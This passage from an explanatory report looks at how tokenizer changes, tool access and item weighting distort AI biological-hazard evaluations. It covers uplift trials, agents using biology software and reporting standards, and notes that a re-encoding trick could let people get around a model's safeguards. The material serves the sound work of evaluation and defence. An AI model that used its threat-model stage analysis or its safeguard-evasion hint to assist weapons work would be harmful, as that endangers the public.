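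Comparing versions at equal cost can give a different result. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have the same price per token, so equal spending buys the same number of tokens, which hold less text in the new version. Sonnet 5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6, so the price of 100,000 old tokens buys 150,000 new ones, which hold as much text as about 115,000 old ones. For long runs, actual bills are a better measure of cost than list prices, because Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed. Summerville found that Opus 4.7 cost 12 to 27% more than Opus 4.6 for the same amount of text in all but the shortest prompts, a smaller increase than in the token counts.

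Equal characters are the better basis for comparing what two versions can do with the same amount of text, and equal cost for comparing what a user could get for the same money. In an invented test of two versions with the same price per token and a ratio of 1.35, the results might be:

| Items | Old version, 100,000 tokens | New version, same cost (100,000 tokens) | New version, same characters (135,000 tokens) |
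|---|---|---|---|
| Prose anchors | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| Exact-character | 50% | 58% | 64% |

At equal cost, the new version improved by 3 points on the prose items and 8 on the exact-character items. At equal characters, which gave it a larger budget, it improved by 6 and 14 points, so the old limit was limiting its performance. The exact-character items therefore gained 5 points more than the prose items at equal cost and 8 more at equal characters. If training helped both kinds of item equally, segmentation could explain at most this extra gain. If training helped the prose items more, segmentation could explain a larger gain. Re-encoding the exact-character items for both versions would help narrow down the cause.

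The evaluator should report the whole range instead of choosing one budget after seeing the scores. The range reflects only the choice of budget and does not include sampling error. With 200 exact-character items and a 95% margin of about 10 points, as in the tools comparison, the 8-point gain at equal cost would be compatible with no improvement, but the 14-point gain at equal characters would not.

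## Judging whether affected items bear on real weapons work

A tokenizer effect matters most for safety if an attacker would need the model itself to read or write exact strings. Some steps in designing and acquiring a weapon depend on exact strings, but people can usually handle those strings with ordinary software. A low score without tools is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. No trial has directly measured how much character errors hinder someone doing dangerous work. The human studies described here used harmless materials or took place entirely on computers.

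### Which stages need exact strings

A threat model describes who might carry out an attack, what resources they have and which steps they must complete. The table divides a biological or chemical threat model into five broad stages. An evaluator would use the stages from the threat model that their test is based on.

| Stage | Dependence on exact strings | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Low, mostly prose | Rarely needed |
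| Design | High, for sequences and chemical notation | Sequence editors, chemical drawing programs |
| Obtaining materials | Moderate, for orders and catalog numbers | Copy and paste |
| Laboratory work | Low, mostly physical skill and short calculations | Calculators |
| Troubleshooting | Mixed, mostly prose and images | Programs that compare sequences |

Anyone who can use a chatbot has a computer or a phone, so they can get most of this software. But they may not know which program to use or what to do with it, and a model could help with that even if it reads sequences badly. Exact strings matter at almost every stage of a cyberattack, but the attacker is already working on a computer, as the models were in AISI's simulated networks.

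### Do sequence items test the real obstacles?

On one view, sequence and notation items test real steps in design and acquisition. A single wrong letter can make a piece of DNA useless, and specialized biological software often needs a correct sequence as its input. By this reasoning, a model that mishandles strings is less useful to an attacker, so its low score is informative.

The opposing view is that the main obstacles are practical troubleshooting, planning and hands-on skill, so character errors are little help in judging how dangerous a model is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than a lack of knowledge does. Attackers may also need laboratories and equipment that a chatbot can't provide.

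The disagreement depends partly on what happens to a wrong string after the model writes it. The error could ruin months of work if a person pastes the string directly into an order, but they might find it in seconds if they first compare the string with a reference sequence.

### Novices working on computers

Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with AI than with other available resources. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving biology novices difficult questions and projects from eight sets of tests.

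Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered written questions, alternating between internet access alone and internet access with AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and knew Python, worked on coding projects under one condition or the other, with up to 13 hours for the longest project. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

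| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task about gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not tested |
| Long virology project | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Overall, AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The long virology project was the one test where AI didn't help. The researchers had given both groups a key scientific paper, which may have made AI less useful.

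The gene-fragment task had the largest gain. Both groups had programming experience and could use ordinary software, but the group without AI still did badly. The models probably helped people work out what to do and write the code to do it. Only about 15 people attempted this task, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result is a reason for evaluators not to assume that software alone makes a sequence task easy.

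Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, which includes questions about DNA and protein sequences, the models scored 60.5% and novices using AI scored 42.2%. A model's score can therefore overstate what an inexperienced person would achieve with it. Scale AI notes that the study was entirely digital, so participants never had to apply their answers in a laboratory.

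### Trials in real laboratories

The largest laboratory trial found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading AI models. Participants spent up to eight weeks on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks represented stages of work with viruses but used harmless materials.

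In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. A later analysis combining all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

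The DNA-assembly task is the most relevant to tokenization because success required two pieces of DNA that matched their reference sequences exactly, apart from certain permitted differences. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on all of them except the final step of DNA assembly. Models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

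This is the best evidence that sequence errors can hinder real work, but it doesn't show that tokenization caused them. A model could miscopy a letter, or it could copy every letter correctly and still recommend the wrong piece of DNA. The researchers also supplied the sequences of the available pieces and the finished products, so participants could have checked a model's suggestion with ordinary software, though some may not have known how.

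The results also complicate the argument that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. More people than expected succeeded at growing cells, even without AI, although the task requires careful physical technique. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly reports that in a 2024 pilot with eight people, AI access produced no visible benefit, but everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift* reports another pilot, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both pilots were too small to settle the question.

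Prose tests can be misleading too. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions, according to a commentary by one of the laboratory trial's authors (METR, 2026). Participants in that trial had access to o3, yet AI did not significantly raise their completion rate. Replacing every sequence item with a prose item therefore wouldn't close the gap between test scores and laboratory performance.

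### AI agents using biological tools

An AI agent could operate specialized software for someone who doesn't know how to use it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2026) tested this with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

The agents first had to choose suitable software for 61 biological tasks, in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions that described only what the software needed to do. Scores were lower, mostly between 30% and 70%, when the questions described a biological design problem. Refusals and content filters accounted for part of the drop, but the models also did worse on the questions they answered. The two sets of questions covered different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate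 the effect of adding biological context.

The researchers then had agents operate two biological programs, with ten attempts for each version of a task. In one task, agents used protein-design software to produce a variant of a harmless fluorescent protein. Several models often succeeded, but none succeeded every time. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes failed to notice that a data file was missing parts of the protein, so its final sequence had the wrong length. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a sequence with the wrong first amino acid, even though the error was visible in the program's output.

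Judging from the logs, these errors appear to come from mistakes in handling data and checking results, though an evaluator who saw only the final sequences might blame the tokenizer. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person supervising the agent could correct many such mistakes, even without knowing the software well. The fully autonomous test may therefore underestimate what a person and an agent could do together.

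The scores could also overstate biological ability. An attempt passed if the agent used the right functions and its protein met basic requirements, such as having the correct length and differing enough from the original. The researchers did not test whether any of the proteins worked, so a pass showed that an agent could operate the software and produce a plausible sequence, but not that it could design a functional protein.

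### What developers' hazard tests contain

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found that models were quickly reaching the top scores on most public tests, and that many private evaluations had too little public detail for outsiders to interpret.

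They considered a virology troubleshooting test more informative than LAB-Bench because it focuses on practical knowledge relevant to the risk, while LAB-Bench covers general biology research, including sequence questions. They noted that the existing tests largely omitted physical skill and access to laboratories, although they thought skeptics might overstate the importance of physical skill. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but didn't rule it out.

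Newer evaluations put more weight on agents and sequences. The table classifies the tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Test | Type |
|---|---|
| Experts and nonexperts try to obtain harmful help | Prose, with people |
| Biologists and AI specialists plan a defense against a crop disease | Prose, with people |
| Virology troubleshooting | Prose and images |
| Long virology tasks | Agentic |
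| DNA design and supplier screening | Sequence-based |
| RNA modeling and design | Sequence-based, with tools |
| Predicting how changes to a viral shell affect its function | Sequence-based |

Three of the five kinds of automated test are sequence-based, although Anthropic plans to retire the one about supplier screening. The other two, the RNA and viral-shell tests, are the only automated tests aimed at novel weapons, and Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 lists the same pair. A tokenizer effect could therefore influence all the automated evidence about novel weapons. In the RNA test, however, the model could use tools for two hours, so it could process the sequences with programs. The test also had a limit of one million tokens, and a tokenizer change could reduce the amount of text that fits within it.

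Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A few misread letters in the automated tests probably wouldn't have changed that judgment. The reviewers also found calculations that were wrong by factors of ten or more. Misread digits could cause such errors, but so could guessing, and some of the model's figures turned out to be guesses.

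### Two ways to misread a score

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biological-risk test is reassuring, while a high score is ambiguous. Tokenization makes a low score less reassuring. Suppose a model scores 35% on a set of sequence items without tools and 85% when it can run a program on a file. An evaluator who planned to investigate any model that scored above 60% would overlook this one if they tested it only without tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the broader point that software for planning and using tools can make a system more capable than the model alone.

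The 85% may include calculations that the program did for the model. This is a bigger problem for estimating tokenizer bias than for estimating danger, because a real user would benefit from those calculations too.

The opposite mistake is to treat a high sequence score as evidence of hazardous competence. A model might score 95% on questions that ask it to reverse or compare sequences but be unable to say which sequence would be useful or why an experiment failed. Evaluators can check for this by testing the same operation on a harmless laboratory sequence. If the model does equally well, its success on the sensitive version may show only that it can edit strings.

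### When to keep, reweight or drop an item

Before looking at the scores, the evaluator should specify the threat model, including the training and software that the threat actor is assumed to have. Specialists can then judge whether each item represents a necessary step and whether a wrong character would make that step fail. The table applies these two criteria to harmless examples.

| Situation | Decision | Example |
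|---|---|---|
| The step needs an exact string, and the model must handle it unaided | Keep the item as it is | Comparing two labels read aloud at a laboratory bench |
| The step needs an exact string, software can handle it, and the item also requires relevant knowledge | Keep the item, but score it with tools | Choosing which pieces of DNA will build an ordinary plasmid |
| The knowledge matters, but the exact string doesn't | Rewrite the item in words | Explaining what a named enzyme does |
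| The item tests only string handling that software would do | Drop it from the hazard score | Counting the letter G in a DNA sequence |
| Relevant items cover one stage much more heavily than others | Reweight by stage | A test with 60 design items and 10 for each of four other stages |

Reweighting can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose a test has 60 sequence items about design and 40 prose items about the other stages. Two models might score as follows.

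| Score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence items, no tools | 40% | 80% |
| Sequence items, with tools | 75% | 85% |
| Prose items | 80% | 60% |
| All items equally weighted, no tools | 56% | 72% |
| Five stages equally weighted, no tools | 72% | 64% |
| Five stages equally weighted, with tools | 79% | 65% |

Model Y leads by 16 points when every item counts equally. If each of the five stages counts equally, the sequence items make up only a fifth of the score, and Model X leads by 8 points, or by 14 when the models can use tools. Experts may disagree about the weights, so it helps to calculate the weight at which the ranking changes. Without tools, Model X leads whenever the sequence items make up less than a third of the total, and with tools that threshold rises to two-thirds.

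Even a well-weighted average can hide an obstacle that would stop the whole project. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, but only 5.2% completed all three core tasks. If an attacker must complete every stage, the evaluator should check each stage as well as the average.

How to treat these items also depends on what the score is meant to show. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an evaluator should use the best result the model achieves under conditions a real attacker could arrange. It is reasonable to drop a string-only item, but not to ignore a success with tools because the model failed without them. To argue that a model is dangerous, the evaluator needs evidence from planning, troubleshooting or realistic projects as well as from sequence items.

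Experts' judgments about which items matter can also be wrong. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were far lower, and the AI group had no advantage. Evaluators should therefore revisit their weights when new trials show which steps people fail to complete.

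## Reporting tokenizer and input details with shared results

Regulators, government institutes and other developers often receive a hazard score with only a short description of the test. If the test included exact-character items, they need to know how the model received the strings and what it could do with them. Existing guidance covers many of these details, but the main checklists don't name the tokenizer. Developers can report a tokenizer's effects without releasing secret test items, or the tokenizer itself if it is closed.

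### What to report

| Detail | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Its name or version, and token counts for the strings | Mistaking a new tokenizer for a change in skill |
| Input format | The prompt template, notation, separators and number format | Treating two different versions of an item as the same |
| Delivery | Inline, file or retrieval | Blaming a failed download on poor biology |
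| Tools | The software available, and whether it could open the sequence | Assuming that a user with ordinary software would do as badly as the model alone |
| Limits | Tokens, characters, time and cost, and how many runs reached a limit | Mistaking an unfinished run for a lack of ability |
| Reasoning | The setting, and the tokens typically used | Comparing a model that spelled the string out with one that answered at once |
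| Refusals | How many, and how the evaluator scored them | Mistaking a refusal for ignorance |
| Scores by item type | Exact-character and prose scores, each with its uncertainty | Mistaking string errors for missing knowledge |

The last row matters because very different models can have the same overall score. In a test with 60 prose items and 40 exact-character items, one model might get 80% of the prose items and 30% of the exact-character items right, while another gets 60% of each right. Both score 60% overall, but the first may be more useful to an attacker who has software for handling strings.

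If a tokenizer is closed, the report can give the exact model version and test date instead of the tokenizer's name. For an open model, the report should name the company that ran it as well as the tokenizer, because several companies may run the same model with different settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model can perform worse because of software bugs or a badly configured chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking in a conversation. A wrong template also changes the tokens around every item.

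The software that connects a model to a test can also greatly affect its score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize as reporting that the model scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a new adapter. The difference has no known connection to tokenization, but someone who saw only one of the scores could badly misjudge the model.

### What existing guidance covers

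In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. In July 2026, the International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside organizations that run automated tests. The table compares both documents with the list above.

| Detail | STREAM | International Network |
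|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Not named | Not named |
| Input format | Prompting method, with examples if possible | Prompt templates |
| Delivery | Only as part of the tools and test environment | Only as part of how items reach the model |
| Tools | Yes | Mostly outside its scope, which excludes tests of agents |
| Limits | Maximum time or tokens | Mostly outside its scope |
| Reasoning | Only as part of the general method | Yes, alongside the results |
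| Refusals | Their effect on the test, for example the number of items | Evaluators should look for them in transcripts |
| Scores by item type | No, but it asks for results under alternative conditions | Separate measurement of a skill's components |

Under STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only to reports that state the model's time or token limit and settings such as temperature. But a token limit is hard to interpret without knowing the tokenizer, because the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text.

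STREAM requires developers either to report tests under major, safety-relevant variations, such as different tools, or to state that they ran none. Re-encoding could count as such a variation when a test depends heavily on exact strings.

The International Network recommends always scoring models' answers the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that works badly for one model shows little about that model's abilities. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could report one score using a common encoding, to compare models, and a second using the encoding that works best for each model.

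In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't mention tokenization. The International Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft, and its list of settings to document doesn't mention tokenization either.

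The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a relevant requirement in Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter, which the International Network summarizes as a duty to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". The summary doesn't mention tokenization, but a tokenizer effect could affect all three. Internal validity is in doubt if awkward token boundaries caused errors that a developer attributes to missing knowledge. A test without tools may have poor external validity if real users would have them. Another evaluator can't fully reproduce a result without knowing the input format and limits.

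NIST has also drafted general templates for documenting models and datasets, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The templates include a field for a model's design, which can describe the inputs the model expects. A developer could list the tokenizer there, but the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so someone reading it strictly might leave out the tokenizer because it is a separate program that runs first. But the draft lets anyone write a "profile" that adds fields for a particular use, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities could add a tokenizer field without waiting for a new standard.

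Sharing these details matters most in joint tests, where several institutes run the same items and combine or compare the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Where more than one organization had reported the same measurement, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts, limits or model versions could cause such differences. Tokenization could add to them if one institute puts spaces between DNA letters and another doesn't.

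### Recent system cards

A report needs to name the model's configuration and give the number of refusals next to the score. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable's extra safeguards prevent it from performing some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so it could score lower than Mythos on a hazard test despite having the same knowledge and tokenizer.

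The September card includes the listed details about tools and limits for the RNA design test described earlier. To compare the result with an older Claude model's, a reader would also need to know how much text could fit within the token limit.

Reasoning settings are easy to misreport. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, from "max effort" to "high effort". The correction also shows that the highest setting doesn't always produce the best score, so it isn't safe to assume a score came from maximum reasoning when a report omits the setting.

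Refusal rates can change between versions too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. Astra could therefore score higher than Sol on harmless stand-in items without being better at biology or at reading strings.

System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, and six days later it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. Anyone who shares a score should give the date of the card it came from. Amironesei and Dunietz also require a version identifier for the documentation.

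As described earlier, the notes to the summary table in the Claude Opus 4.8 card leave out the tokenizer change. This is the clearest gap involving tokenization, and a sentence about the tokenizer and the token ratio for each test would have fixed it.

### Closed tokenizers and secret items

A developer can describe the effect of a closed tokenizer without publishing its vocabulary. Besides token counts, it can report the number of items in which a token crosses the edge of the sequence that decides the answer, for example "31 of 80 items". Outside evaluators usually can't work this out because they can't see the token boundaries. The developer can also report how much the score changed after re-encoding, with a confidence interval.

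Secret items need a similar approach. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding dangerous test items but sharing how the evaluator created and checked them, along with other descriptive information and, possibly, invented examples. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. For a sequence test, the public version could include median token counts, separate scores and a harmless sample item. A government institute could receive the items and full logs.

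Token counts for individual items may reveal more than medians do. Someone who suspected that the test contained a particular sequence could count its tokens with a public service and see whether the count matched a reported one. A match wouldn't prove the guess, but for a long sequence it could be a useful clue.

Some re-encoding results are sensitive. If splitting the text in a particular way makes a model refuse less often, publishing the method could help people get around the model's safeguards. In that case, the public report can give the size of the change and leave out the method.

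Readers then have to trust a summary they can't check. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. As the third party, an institute could confirm that the developer classified the items before seeing any scores and counted the tokens correctly.

### Is it worth the effort?

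Evaluators already omit many of the basic details needed to reproduce their results. Reuel and colleagues found at least one missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measurement they examined. They looked for settings such as the prompt template, token limit and use of reasoning, but not the tokenizer. Where developers and outsiders reported the same results, the developers gave none of these details and the outsiders gave only 16.6% of them.

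Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have been slow to adopt forms they have to complete by hand, and a longer form could make this worse. Documentation also takes staff time and can delay a release, although Amironesei and Dunietz point out that thorough records can save work later.

Most of the eight details take little effort to report, because the testing software can record them automatically. The evaluator chose the limits, tools, reasoning setting and prompt before the run. Experts need time to classify the items, but only once per test. Re-encoding takes the most resources, because every model has to run the items at least one more time.

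The share of exact-character items shows whether that expense is justified:

change in overall score = share of exact-character items × change in their score

A 20-point tokenizer effect on exact-character items changes the overall score by one point if those items make up 5% of the test, and by 12 points if they make up 60%. A 12-point change could move a model across a safety threshold. It therefore makes sense to require the basic details for every test, but to require re-encoding only when a plausible effect could change a decision. NIST's draft profiles allow conditional requirements like this.

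### A completed report

Heron 2 is an invented model that took an invented biology test of 120 prose items and 80 exact-character items. It got 122 of the 200 right in the main run, or 61%. The completed report shows why that figure alone would be misleading. The report's margins are 95% intervals and cover only the uncertainty from the number of items.

| Detail | Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Model | Version of October 14, 2026, run by its developer with reduced safeguards |
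| Tokenizer | Closed, and new since Heron 1. The exact strings have a median of 2.4 characters per token, compared with 2.9 for Heron 1. |
| Input format | DNA in capital letters without spaces, and numbers without commas. The prompt template is public. |
| Delivery and tools | Main run: inline, no tools. Second run, exact-character items only: files, Python and sequence-analysis software. |
| Limits per item | Main run: 16,000 tokens, or about 56,000 characters. Tool run: 200,000 tokens, or about 700,000 characters. |
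| Runs that reached the limit | Main run: 0 of 200. Tool run: 5 of 80. |
| Average cost per item | Main run: $0.05. Tool run: $0.80. |
| Reasoning | High setting, with a median of 3,100 tokens per answer in the main run |
| Refusals | Main run: 6 prose items and 4 exact-character items, all scored as wrong. Tool run: none. |
| Prose score | 90 of 120 (75%, ±8 points) |
| Exact-character score, no tools | 32 of 80 (40%, ±11 points) |
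| Exact-character score, files and tools | 60 of 80 (75%, ±9 points) |
| Re-encoding with spaces, no tools | Exact-character items rose from 32 to 44 correct, and prose items fell from 90 to 88. The difference between the two changes is 17 points (95% interval 4 to 29). Refusals did not change. |
| Withheld | All test items. A government institute has checked their classification and the token counts. |
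| Harmless sample item | Into how many pieces does EcoRI cut the linear DNA CAGAATTCCGTGAATTCA? |
| Interpretation | The score without tools understates what a user with ordinary software could achieve. The usual token boundaries probably explain part of the shortfall, although the spaces may also have helped the model keep its place. Without re-encoding results for other models, the report can't show whether the test favors one of them. |
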